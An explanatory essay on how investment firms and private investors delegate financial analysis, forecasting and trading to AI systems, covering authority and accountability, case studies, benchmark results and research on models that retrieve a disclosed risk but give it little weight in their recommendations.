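# Delegating financial judgement to AI: who analyses, who decides and who answers for it

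## What financial judgement consists of and what it means to delegate it

Financial judgement is a conclusion about a company, a loan or an investment that goes beyond the figures in the accounts. Examples include a forecast of next year's earnings, an estimate of what a share is worth and advice to sell it. Banks, brokers and fund managers have long employed trained analysts to reach such conclusions and left the decision to someone more senior. AI systems can now do much of the analysts' work, but a person or a committee usually still signs off on the decision. How meaningful that approval is depends on which parts of the work the system has taken over and on what the person signing knows.

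Financial firms began handing judgements to machines decades ago. Lenders use credit scores, which estimate the likelihood of repayment from a fixed set of facts about the borrower. Quantitative funds trade on rules that their researchers derive from market data. Robo-advisers, online services that spread after about 2010, choose a portfolio based on a client's answers to a questionnaire. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) divides this history into algorithmic, machine-learning and "agentic" finance, and distinguishes them more by how much of the decision process the models cover than by how sophisticated the models are.

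The newest systems use large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They write by making such predictions repeatedly. Given an annual report and a question, a language model can produce an answer, a summary or a recommendation. According to Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, the change after 2022 was that software could work directly on the filings, transcripts, emails and client notes that analysts spend their days on.

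On its own, a language model only returns text. An AI agent is software built around one or more models that carries out several steps by itself and can use tools, for example to fetch data or place an order. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example that a language model can describe a trading strategy, while an agent can execute the trades. An agent's tools limit what it can do, so one without access to a brokerage account cannot trade, however good its model. An AI analyst is an AI system that reads financial material and returns a judgement, not just the facts it was asked to find, whether or not it can also act.

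### From the filing to the decision

Financial judgement consists of seven steps: finding the facts, calculating, interpreting, forecasting, recommending, deciding and answering for the result. In the example used here, a pension fund has to decide whether to keep its shares in Norfield, an invented manufacturer. Norfield owes 330 million and earned 100 million from its operations last year. Its bank loan has a covenant, a condition the borrower promises to keep, that caps debt at 3.5 times yearly operating earnings. If Norfield breached it, the bank could typically demand early repayment or set harsher terms.

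In a conventional firm, several people share these steps. The Congressional Research Service, in *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity* (2003), distinguishes sell-side analysts, who work for brokerage firms and provide research for their clients, from buy-side analysts, who work for institutional investors such as mutual and pension funds. Sell-side analysts can have a reason to favour the companies they cover. Many of the more popular ones work for firms that also sell investment banking services to companies the analysts cover, according to *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, an investor alert from the SEC, the US securities regulator. The buy-side analyst advises a portfolio manager, who chooses what the fund holds. An investment committee oversees the manager, and an investment policy statement sets out the client's aims and the risks the fund may take.

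| Step | Result for Norfield | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the facts | Debt of 330 million, earnings of 100 million, a cap of 3.5 | Sell-side and buy-side analysts |
| Calculate | Debt is 3.3 times earnings; a breach follows if earnings drop below 94.3 million | The same analysts |
| Interpret | A fall of about 5.7% is enough, and an ordinary bad year could bring it | The same analysts |
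| Forecast | Earnings of 96 million next year, with one chance in three of a breach | The same analysts |
| Recommend | Sell half the holding before the next results | Sell-side analyst to clients, buy-side analyst to the portfolio manager |
| Decide | The fund sells, or keeps the shares | Portfolio manager, or the committee for large positions |
| Answer for the result | An explanation to the client, and possibly compensation | Manager, committee and firm |

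Dividing 330 million by 3.5 gives 94.3 million, the lowest earnings at which the present debt still meets the covenant. That is 5.7% below last year's figure, and anyone with the filing can check the calculation. Interpretation is harder to check. The loan agreement may let Norfield add one-off costs back to its earnings, the bank may have waived a breach before, or last year may have been unusually good. Competent analysts will weigh these possibilities differently, and nobody can check the forecast until Norfield reports again. The recommendation also depends on the client. The same one-in-three chance of a breach may be a reason for a pension fund to sell and for a specialist in troubled companies to buy. Judgement in the proper sense therefore starts at the third step.

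Many accounts of AI in investment firms draw the line between machine and human at that point. *AI in Finance* (2026), from the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, gives the example of a model that extracts executive pay and governance details from company documents and puts them in a table. The analyst then checks the data, corrects errors and works out what the details mean. The technology does not require this division of work, since a language model will produce an interpretation, a forecast and a recommendation as readily as a table.

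Success at an early step also proves little about the later ones. A user who sees a model quote Norfield's 3.5 cap from a long filing will tend to assume that the recommendation took it into account. *Reading Is Not Using* (Liu and Liu, 2026) tests that assumption. It draws on accounting research, which treats acquiring information and integrating it into a judgement as separate operations, each requiring its own effort. A tool can make the first much easier without making the second any easier.

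Sisodia divides finance work more coarsely, into five layers: retrieve, transform, analyse, recommend and "own the decision". The last layer combines making a choice with answering for it, which the seven steps treat separately. The same person often does both, but this need not be so, and it frequently won't be in a firm with an AI analyst.

### Delegation, authority and accountability

Delegating a task means giving it to another party, leaving them some choice over how to do it, and then accepting or rejecting the result. That choice of method separates delegation from using a tool. A spreadsheet that divides 330 by 100 follows its formula, but an analyst, human or AI, who is asked whether Norfield is safe has to choose which figures matter, and the manager who asked sees mainly the conclusion. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026),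 distinguishes delegation from splitting a task into parts, because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, and therefore accountability for the outcome.

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over what is decided. The terms come from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Aghion and Tirole. They argued that a badly informed superior does best to approve a well-informed subordinate's proposal as long as their aims are close enough, so real authority passes to whoever has the information.

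Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as an actor's duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court or an auditor, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. Liability is the narrower, legal duty to pay for a loss or suffer a penalty. Bovens counts fines and civil remedies among the possible consequences of being held to account, but a manager can also lose a client or a job without owing anyone money.

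Each of these can lie with a different party. Suppose an AI analyst reads Norfield's filing, forecasts earnings of 98 million and recommends keeping the shares. The portfolio manager has sixty holdings to review and agrees after a few minutes. Norfield then earns 93 million, breaches the covenant and loses a third of its market value. The manager held formal authority, under a mandate from the committee. Real authority lay largely with the AI analyst, or with the people who chose it and set it up, because nobody else had formed a view of Norfield. The manager now has to explain the holding to the committee, and the firm has to explain it to the client. The firm may be liable for the loss if it broke a legal duty. Otherwise, no one is liable and the client bears the loss.

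The manager could instead have spent two days on the loan agreement and telephoned Norfield's finance director. That call might have produced soft information, which is hard to put into a data field, such as the director's explanation of a weak quarter. The manager could then have overridden the AI analyst's recommendation or agreed with it for independent reasons, and in either case would have held real as well as formal authority. If the manager had agreed, the file would look much the same as it would after a quick signature.

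Accountability is harder to delegate than authority. Tomašev and colleagues include a transfer of accountability in their framework, and allow the recipient to be an AI system. Present AI systems cannot be accountable under Bovens's definition, because his actors are individuals or organisations, and a language model has no money, licence or career to lose. An AI analyst can give written reasons for its recommendations, which help whoever must account for the decision. But Bovens is explicit that transparency alone is not accountability, which requires someone who is obliged to answer.

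### Levels of delegation

A firm can delegate financial judgement by degrees. Engineers have graded automation for decades; *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea equipment. For finance, *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) proposes four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. An assisting system would retrieve Norfield's debt and the covenant for the fund. A recommending system would propose a sale but not submit the order. A system acting with approval would submit the order once the manager agreed. An autonomous system would sell without asking, normally within limits such as a maximum order size or a list of permitted investments. The same underlying model could be used at all four levels.

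In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user. In order of increasing agent autonomy, the user may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver is contacted only when the agent gets stuck or needs approval for something consequential, while an observer can read the logs and switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a firm can make a very capable agent ask before every step. They also warn that approvers may lose interest and approve requests without scrutiny, and that an agent that needs only a simple approval can be about as risky as one that needs none.

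Both scales describe who may act, but give much less information about who formed the view behind the action. A firm whose own rules allow AI only to "recommend" may already have given up most of the real authority.

At high levels of delegation, people may do no more than set the limits. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system of 44 agents that forecast returns for whole classes of assets, build portfolios by 21 competing methods, and criticise and vote on one another's proposals. People write the investment policy statement that the agents must follow, and an agent drafts a final memo for the board with the recommendation and the dissenting views. The authors, who founded a company in this field, see the human role as rising from doing the analysis to designing and overseeing it. They contrast the system with investment committees that meet monthly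 or quarterly and deliberate for a few hours, and with analysts who can cover only 10 to 20 shares in depth. The contrast is fair but incomplete, because a board member with the same few hours may be the first person to examine any of the reasoning.

### Matching delegation to the decision

How far to delegate might depend on the decision. Tomašev and colleagues list task properties that bear on this, including criticality (how severe the consequences of failure would be), verifiability (how hard and costly it is to check the result) and reversibility (how far the effects can be undone). They give a financial trade as one example of an irreversible task. Sisodia combines the same considerations in a "Decision Delegation Matrix", which he offers as a synthesis and "not a regulatory standard".

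| | Weak independent verification | Strong independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Serious consequences, hard to undo | People decide; AI retrieves, reworks material and explores scenarios | AI may recommend or prepare the action; a person must sign |
| Minor consequences, easy to undo | AI assists, and people check its output before use | AI may carry out selected actions within limits, with monitoring and a way back |

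An agent can compute debt ratios for a thousand companies unsupervised, because a second program can recompute them and a wrong entry is easy to correct. Selling the fund's entire stake in Norfield needs supervision, because the fund could reverse the sale only by buying the shares back at whatever the price had become, and no one can verify the forecast behind the sale until the next results.

Other cases fit less well. The matrix puts consequence and reversibility on one axis, but a tiny trade is irreversible and hardly matters, while a draft decision to lend a large sum matters a great deal and the bank can still withdraw it. Forecasts pose a deeper problem because nobody can verify one in advance, whether a machine or a person made it. Weak verification is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer the person. The case for human ownership has to rest on evidence that the person's judgement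 improves the result, or on the need for someone who can be made to answer for it. Sisodia leaves open whether measures of consequence, reversibility and verification would predict which delegations turn out safe.

Verification can also mean showing afterwards how a decision came about. In an experiment Han reports on credit data, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal, and the updated model's explanation did not account for it. Han concludes that a firm should delegate no more authority than its retained evidence can support, and should reauthorise the system whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the evidence changes materially. For the fund that owns Norfield, this means keeping the filing, the model's outputs and the data its tools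 returned on the day of the recommendation. Recording the model's version would not be enough, because an outside provider may control and change the rest of the environment in which the model ran.

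## Which tasks firms and investors have handed to AI

By late 2026, AI systems at several large investment firms were doing much of the first five steps of financial judgement, from finding the facts to recommending. In the arrangements firms have described most fully, people still made the decision, though they sometimes approved a trading rule rather than each trade made under it. Some private investors let AI agents trade for them without asking them first. Neither firms nor private investors had handed AI the last step, answering for the result.

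| Task | What the AI system does | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Devising trading rules at Man Group, a hedge fund company | Proposes, codes and tests a rule | Developers check the code and a committee approves the rule |
| Investment research at Balyasny, another hedge fund company | Condenses documents, analyses scenarios and estimates the odds of mergers | The investment team that uses the output |
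| Voting clients' shares in US companies at JPMorgan | Collects data, researches proposals and recommends votes | Voting staff, with portfolio managers or a committee for harder cases |
| Trading by customers of Robinhood, Webull and Moomoo | Chooses and places trades | The customer writes the instructions but need not approve each trade |
| Household finance, for users of ChatGPT and Gemini | Explains, compares and advises | The user, who also carries out the decision |

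### Trading rules at Man Group

Man Group's Boston unit, Man Numeric, trades on signals, which are rules that use data to predict which investments will do well. By July 2025 the unit was using an AI system, AlphaGPT, to devise new signals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025). The newsletter AI Street describes three agents: one proposes ideas, one writes the code and one evaluates the result.

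Gary Collier, the firm's chief technology officer, described the sequence in a July 2026 podcast, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*. The system reads academic papers and labelled datasets and looks for economic ideas worth testing. It names each idea and writes out the reasoning in English. Other agents then code the idea, fetch market data and run a backtest, a simulation of how the rule would have traded in the past. Further agents evaluate the output.

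In AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*, the senior portfolio manager Ziang Fang says that human and machine ideas go through the same review. Developers read the code line by line, and the signal must meet the investment committee's thresholds before it trades. Monitoring tools then compare its live performance with the research results. Fang also says that people review every step, but much of that review presumably consists of reading logs afterwards, since nobody sees the output until the system has finished a backtest. By then the evaluating agent may have discarded ideas that no person will ever consider.

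Fang says one problem his team met was testing too many ideas. Researchers usually accept a signal if its t-ratio, the average return divided by the statistical uncertainty of that average, exceeds 2. About 23 in every 1,000 worthless signals would pass by luck, so a system that produces ideas in minutes also produces false successes quickly. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research* recounts that the finance researchers Harvey, Liu and Zhu proposed a threshold of 3 in 2016. That threshold would let through only about one in 1,000. Man Numeric forbids both people and machines to reverse a signal after seeing the backtest. Otherwise, a signal that lost money by chance could be reversed and accepted, which would double the number of lucky passes.

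Reading the code guards against another fault, which Man Group calls drift. This happens when the system describes one idea but programs a slightly different one. The written hypothesis is meant to help the firm explain its trades. Collier said the firm never wants its only explanation for a trade to be that the AI did it. The committee can question a stated reason, but a language model can write a plausible reason for a rule that worked by luck, so the reason is weaker evidence than the signal's later record in live trading.

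Collier said the committee had approved 15 or 20 AI-originated models. Hedgeweek, citing an earlier Bloomberg report, gave a figure of several dozen signals. The counts may differ because one model can combine several signals. Both figures come from the firm itself. Collier did not say how many ideas the committee had rejected, so it is hard to judge how strict the committee is. Each approval also covers every trade the model later generates.

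Man Group also employs portfolio managers who choose investments themselves. Such a manager may follow 50 companies, and agents now read the earnings reports, brokers' research and podcasts that the manager has no time for. Tushara Fernando, the firm's head of data and AI, described an agent that transcribed and condensed a podcast in which the head of engineering at a large cloud company said that data-centre capacity was becoming scarce. The manager was looking for the next bottleneck in the AI industry and would probably never have met the speaker. In FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026), Antoine Forterre, the firm's finance and operations chief, says that agents have cut the time for this kind of company analysis by 80%. Agents increasingly select what these managers read before they choose investments.

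### Research at Balyasny and Bridgewater

The main public account of Balyasny's AI platform is *How Balyasny Asset Management built an AI research engine* (2026), a customer story by OpenAI, which is a supplier to the firm. According to the story, about 95% of Balyasny's roughly 180 investment teams actively use the platform, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Balyasny's internal models. It takes in filings, market research and earnings material, sometimes tens of thousands of documents for one task.

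One of Balyasny's agents analyses central bankers' speeches and has cut the time for an economic scenario analysis from two days to about 30 minutes. Another tracks announced mergers and revises the probability of each deal as new filings and press releases appear. Teams used to do this with spreadsheets and manual alerts. A merger probability is a forecast, so at least some teams have handed over forecasting, the fourth step, as well as the reading and arithmetic before it.

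OpenAI says less about who can stop the system. At Balyasny, a central group of 20 specialists builds the tools, sets compliance limits and restricts each team's access to data. The teams decide how to use AI in their own process, and the output is meant to inform human decisions. OpenAI doesn't describe a separate committee, like Man Group's, that reviews an agent's conclusions. The figures also don't show whether the conclusions are good. Balyasny tests models for forecasting accuracy, among other qualities, but OpenAI publishes no scores and reports only that analysts have more confidence in the output. Saving time also makes the reviewer's job harder, because someone who spent two days on the speeches would have known them well enough to notice a doubtful conclusion.

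Bridgewater Associates, a third hedge fund company, has gone further towards letting a machine form the whole view. It runs a $2 billion AI fund, and AI Street reported that its chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, said in March 2025 that the fund's excess returns were "uncorrelated to what our humans do". That would make the fund valuable to clients who already invest in Bridgewater's other funds, but harder to supervise, because staff could not treat a disagreement with their own view as a sign of error. Bridgewater has also published research on a forecasting system in which one agent searches the news, several others make and debate forecasts, and a supervising agent settles their disagreements before a final statistical correction. The system matched skilled human forecasters on standard tests. AI Street does not connect this system to the fund's trades, or report what data the fund uses or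 who approves its positions.

### Shareholder votes at JPMorgan

Shareholders vote at company meetings on directors, executive pay and other proposals. Fund managers vote on their clients' behalf, and many rely on proxy advisers, which research the proposals and recommend how to vote. Two such firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, hold more than 90% of the market, according to Banking Dive. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm told clients that it would replace outside advisers with an in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, for votes at US companies.

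JPMorgan's tool analyses the firm's own data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. IPE, a magazine for institutional investors, reported that the tool would take over data collection, research and recommendations from outside advisers. JPMorgan had therefore delegated these steps long before it had the software. Bringing them inside the firm makes it harder to blame an outside adviser for a bad vote.

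Fortune (2026) reported that JPMorgan had cut all ties with the two advisers and would rely solely on Proxy IQ, but J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) describe a narrower change. Staff who decide votes on US companies read only in-house research, but for other countries they may still read outside research. Outside voting services administer the firm's voting instructions everywhere and make some of the decisions, for example where JPMorgan has a conflict of interest or holds the shares only in certain index funds.

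An employee called the proxy administrator oversees the remaining votes. Some guidelines fix the vote in advance, and the administrator must review and record any departure from them. JPMorgan calls this an override, meaning an override of the firm's guidelines, not of the AI's recommendation. The firm votes case by case on executive pay, mergers and contested elections. For these, the administrator judges whether the firm's experience of similar votes is enough or whether portfolio managers should decide. The administrator can then refer the matter to a committee of senior staff from the investment, legal, compliance and risk departments.

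These rules settle who has formal authority. The guidelines describe the process without mentioning AI, so they do not show how many votes follow the tool's recommendation without anyone reading the company's documents. The workload suggests that staff can read closely for only some votes. At the end of 2025 the firm had 31 stewardship specialists, seven more than a year earlier, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). If they alone covered 3,000 meetings, each would have nearly 100, many of them within the same few weeks. Portfolio managers and analysts share the work, but they have other jobs. Rob Hardy, the firm's former head of stewardship, suggests in IPE that clients ask their managers which votes are automated, which a person always reviews and what triggers a review.

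### How common these arrangements are

Firms that talk publicly about their AI are unlikely to be typical. In a 2024 survey by the CFA Institute, 27% of investment professionals in analytical roles used generative AI to prepare research reports and 16% used it for industry and company analysis. For valuation, 90% used Excel. In a newer survey by the consultancy Mercer, cited in a CFA Institute article, 55% of asset managers used AI somewhere in the investment process. The CFA Institute's figures count individuals who used AI for a particular task, whereas Mercer's counts firms that used it anywhere in the process, so the gap between them doesn't show that use has grown.

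Only 8% of managers in Mercer's survey reported a measurable improvement in returns. The CFA Institute article attributes this partly to firms automating the easiest tasks first, such as summarising an earnings call in two minutes instead of two hours, which may have little to do with choosing better investments. The low figure means that most firms adopting AI have no evidence from their own results that it improves their investment decisions. AI may still be helping, since returns vary so much that a small improvement can take years to detect.

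### What individuals ask for

Until recently, private investors mostly used AI for advice. In *From Information to Delegation*, Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million prompts that 6,304 people in the United States and India sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between August and October 2025. Half of the Americans and 44% of the Indians had at least one conversation about financial services.

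The researchers trained a program to sort these conversations by how much authority the user gave the AI. At the lowest level, the AI only gives information, such as how compound interest works. At the next, it shapes a decision by comparing two accounts or saying whether to refinance a mortgage. At the highest, it acts, for instance by finding the best savings account and moving the money. One conversation can count at several levels.

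| Role of the AI | Share of US financial conversations | Share of Indian financial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Almost all the requests to act were exact instructions about budgeting and tracking. Requests that left the AI free to choose and carry out a transaction rounded to zero in both countries. Bilal and colleagues had so few real examples of requests to act that they added artificial ones to train their program, and the artificial ones made up 82% to 96% of the examples for each type. Counts of these requests are therefore rough, but the shortage of real examples supports the finding that people seldom made them. The participants were paid volunteers and younger than the general population, which if anything should have made them more willing to experiment.

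Bilal and colleagues conclude that users keep ultimate authority over their decisions, but their data support this only for formal authority. The conversations show what people asked for but not what they did afterwards, and someone who asks whether to refinance and simply follows the answer has given up real authority without asking the AI to act. Such requests for advice were common, with 22.6% of the American users and 19.3% of the Indian users asking for help finding the best product or strategy, most often about investments.

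### Agents that trade for their owners

People may also have seldom asked chatbots to act because a chatbot without access to their accounts could not do so. Several brokers have since provided that access. Customers of Robinhood and Webull can link an agent such as Claude or Codex to an account and let it buy and sell by itself, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times reprinted. Moomoo introduced agent trading in April 2026.

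The customer writes the instructions, which can be as simple as buying energy shares when oil prices rise. Other investors leave more to the agent. Dean Ahrens, who is 19, uses an agent to search data on options trades for large bets that probably come from institutions. The agent scores the bets and copies the best one if it meets his criteria. Colin Edsman, a hairdresser and stay-at-home father, runs a small team of agents that look for investments, check open positions before the market closes and write a weekly report. Both men leave interpretation, forecasting and individual decisions to their agents, but still choose the method and limits.

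Robinhood keeps the agent's portfolio in a separate account and notifies the customer of every trade. The separate account limits the money at risk if the customer puts only a modest amount in it. Because a notification is not a request for approval, a customer who reads one may be able to stop only the next trade. Feng and colleagues call a person in this position an observer.

Neil McDonald, who runs Moomoo's US business, estimates that agents could carry out about 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of 2026, though his company sells the service. Even if he is right, far fewer than 20% of customers may be using agents, because software that trades all day generates more volume than a person who trades once a month. His forecast is therefore compatible with the low delegation figures that Bilal and colleagues found in conversations from 2025.

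Evidence that these agents make money is thin. Ahrens says that he turned $3,000 into $8,000 within months, but one risky success among the customers a newspaper chose to interview is weak evidence of how the others did. In a series of contests called Alpha Arena, the start-up Nof1 gave eight leading AI models $10,000 each to trade US technology shares for two weeks at a time. Republic World, citing Bloomberg, reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of the money. Such short contests cannot establish how well a model would do over several years. However, the models behaved very differently under identical instructions, with xAI's Grok making 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen making 1,418. A customer who switches models may therefore change the trading strategy even if the instructions stay the same.

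## How a language model turns a company filing into a recommendation

An AI analyst typically loads a company's filing, finds the relevant facts, calculates ratios, summarises its findings in notes and then produces a recommendation such as buy, hold or sell. A reviewer can check the facts, ratios and notes against the filing. The recommendation is harder to check because nothing in the output reliably shows which facts it depended on.

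### From the filing to the verdict

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words, and an annual report can exceed 100,000 tokens. Developers can give the model the whole report at once, split it into chunks for the model to read in turn, or store it in a database from which the model fetches passages. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026), a test of entry-level analyst work, uses a database. The AI agent being tested can search the SEC's collection of filings and the web, download pages, query the stored documents, look up share prices and use a calculator. A log of these actions shows which documents the agent opened, but not which relevant passages its searches missed.

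Some agents search repeatedly. OpenAI's Deep Research agent, which *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) examines, cycles through planning, searching, reading, extracting, synthesising and verifying. The agent does its own verifying, so this step does not replace an independent reviewer.

How well a model finds facts depends on its tools. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a 500-question test, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus differed by 71 percentage points depending on which tools were available, and about half of that gap was because the model gave up. Accuracy also differed by subject, with the model answering 94.6% of questions about cash flow correctly and 86.9% of those about operating measures.

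A system can also supply a page number and a word-for-word quotation with each figure, so that software can check them. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,000 questions about the filings of 45 large US companies. On a first attempt without extended reasoning, the best model answered 82.7% of the answerable questions correctly with a valid quotation, and the worst 17.1%. Depending on the model and the set-up, between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 questions were wrong but still passed every automatic check.

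On the first attempt, 57% of these undetected errors had the wrong scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions, and 30% used a figure from the wrong period or column of the right line. For a question about Bank of America's derivatives, one model quoted the correct line but picked −2,874 from it instead of 3,145. Nandula also let the models try again after a failed check. Retrying raised accuracy slightly but significantly increased the undetected errors of four models, since a model can find a line that happens to contain its wrong number. Large investment firms use much stronger models, which should make fewer such mistakes, but the check would be no better at catching them, because one genuine line can contain several figures.

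A model can calculate a ratio by predicting the digits of the answer, as it predicts any other text, or by using a calculator or writing a short program. A program is easier to review because anyone can run it again. Models differ little in how well they calculate. In *BigFinanceBench* (2026), a set of 928 research questions, the calculation scores of nine models ranged from 84.1% to 87.6%.

A model can do the arithmetic correctly but calculate the wrong thing. In one example published by Vals AI, a model was asked whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of their premiums on care, depending on the type of plan. For 2025 the model divided $157.7 billion of medical costs by $171.6 billion of premiums, got 91.9% and concluded that Centene as a whole owed nothing. The answer passed every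 check. However, the rule applies to individual plans, and only further down did the model report the figure a reader would need first, a $294 million liability that Centene had recorded for plans below the minimum.

In systems with several agents, the agent that makes the final recommendation may receive only the other agents' notes. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) prints the instructions for one such system, TradingAgents. Its final agent receives a research plan, a trader's proposal, a risk analysis and lessons from earlier decisions. It is told to choose one of five ratings, from buy to sell, and to "be decisive". A fixed rule then turns the rating into a position. FinMem, another system in the study, labels each decision to identify the stored evidence it cites. A reviewer can look up that evidence but cannot tell from the labels whether it changed the decision.

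| Step | What a reviewer can see, if the system keeps records | What can go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Documents opened and searches made | A search misses a relevant passage |
| Retrieve | Page and quoted line | The figure has the wrong unit, period or column |
| Calculate | Inputs and formula | The ratio does not fit the question |
| Condense | The notes | The notes omit a risk or a caveat |
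| Give a verdict | Rating and written reasons | A fact in the reasons had no effect on the rating |

### Scores on analyst tasks

Leading models score close together on older tests of financial question answering. In *FINESSE-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored within three points of one another on each of three such tests, with scores from 80% to 96%. But on questions in the style of professional exams, the older GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.4 on four of five sets, by up to 19 points. A firm therefore cannot assume that a newer model is better at its particular task.

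Vals AI's test is harder because most answers require several documents. It is meant to match the level of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. Each question has a list of checks, and an answer that fails a crucial one scores zero. On 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the 81 models with 65.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53.5%. Price was a poor guide to accuracy. GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 57.9%, less than a percentage point below Claude Opus 5.5, but cost $0.10 per question compared with $9.03.

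The type of work made more difference than the choice among leading models. The best score was 84.8% for analysing earnings, but 52.0% for comparing the valuations of similar companies and 34.5% for financial modelling, which includes estimating a company's value from its future cash flows. If an answer counts only when it passes every check, the best overall score falls to 55.8%. A reviewer can therefore expect errors or omissions in nearly half of even the best system's answers, at least on questions this hard.

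These percentages depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.7 led an earlier version in June 2026 with 64.4%, according to Vals AI, but scored only 51.5% on the October version. Three language models graded the answers, which adds some uncertainty. Newer models have appeared since, and two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, were among the top three on Vals AI's general index in mid-November, so the October scores may understate what the best systems can now do.

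Vals AI chose questions with a single correct answer. Its scores measure reading, calculation and the use of professional conventions. They don't measure whether a model forecasts as well as a human analyst, or whether it takes the facts it finds into account when it makes a recommendation.

### A risk that the model found but did not use

Liu and Liu tested this with the annual reports of twelve US companies. For each company they wrote a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a covenant that the company was close to breaching or the cost of settling a lawsuit. They also wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length to go in the same place. They define the disclosure's decision influence as the verdict with the disclosure minus the average verdict with neutral text in its place:

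*influence(L) = D(risk, L) − [D(neutral 1, L) + … + D(neutral 5, L)] ÷ 5*

Here *L* is the document's length in tokens, and *D* is the probability that the model assigns to "sell" when it has to choose between buy, hold and sell. If that probability is 40% with the risk and averages 37% without it, the risk's influence is three percentage points. An average is used because any change of wording shifts a model's answer a little.

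Liu and Liu condensed each company's material into a filing of 2,000 tokens, then expanded it to 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens with accounting and legal text unrelated to the company. Because the information about the company stayed the same, the added length should not have changed the model's recommendation. To measure noise, they inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company the same way they had inserted the risk. In separate runs, they asked the model directly what the filing disclosed about the risk.

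Their main model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They also tested a version with 27 billion.

| Length in tokens | Influence, primary model | Influence, larger model | Risk retrieved, primary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 10.5 points | 12 of 12 companies |
| 8,000 | 0.5 points | 2.6 points | 12 of 12 |
| 32,000 | 0.1 points | 2.5 points | 12 of 12 |
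| 128,000 | 0.4 points | 3.4 points | 12 of 12 |

In filings of the two longest lengths, the risk had no more effect on the primary model's verdict than an irrelevant paragraph. Yet the model could still give the facts for all twelve companies, and it never reported the risk in filings that lacked it. When Liu and Liu asked instead about the chance of a credit-rating downgrade, the risk's influence also fell with length, from 4.9 points in the shortest filing to 0.6 in the longest.

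They also wrote seven versions of each risk, from almost harmless to near default. In the short filing, the probability of "sell" was 23 points higher for the worst version than for the mildest. At 128,000 tokens, the difference was only four points. The model still put 79% of pairs in the right order, down from 93% in the short filing. An investor who used such a model to rank companies might therefore notice little wrong, but one who used it to decide how much to sell would get nearly the same answer for a small risk as for a grave one.

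Evidence from real disclosures is weaker but consistent with this. Liu and Liu removed a genuine disclosure from each of 20 annual reports and compared the models' verdicts with and without it. In a short excerpt, the disclosure raised the larger model's probability of "sell" by an average of 3.7 points, though the margin of error just included zero. In the complete report, the disclosure did not raise it, even though the model could retrieve the facts in all 20 cases. The primary model did not respond to the real disclosures even in the excerpts.

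### Why generic notes fail and a targeted restatement works

The way the primary model carries earlier text forward partly explains this. It can look back at individual passages, and it keeps a running summary of fixed size. When Liu and Liu replaced the running summary for the short filings with one from a neutral filing, about two-thirds of the risk's influence disappeared, although the risk was still in the text. Blocking the model from looking back at the risk removed 44% to 48% of the influence. Both routes therefore contribute, and their shares need not add up to 100% because the routes affect each other.

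The model's internal record of the risk stayed intact at the place where the model had read about it, however long the document was. A direct question about a covenant can lead the model back to that place. A request for a verdict on the whole company doesn't indicate where to look, and a running summary of fixed size presumably keeps less of each fact as the text gets longer.

If the fact is lost on the way to the verdict, restating it next to the decision should help. Liu and Liu compared four ways of organising the work for the primary model:

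| Method | Influence at 2,000 tokens | Influence at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the filing and decide | 3.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Take notes on each chunk and decide from the notes | −0.1 points | −0.1 points |
| Repeat the risk paragraph word for word before deciding | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Answer a question about the risk, then decide with that answer and the filing in view | 12.6 points | 8.5 points |

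The 8.5-point figure comes from filings in which the unrelated text came before the company's material. When the unrelated text came after it, the same method gave 5.5 points. A restatement the researchers wrote worked about as well as the model's own, so the model does not have to write it. Repeating the original paragraph had no clear effect, which suggests that the answer's compact, structured form matters as well as its position.

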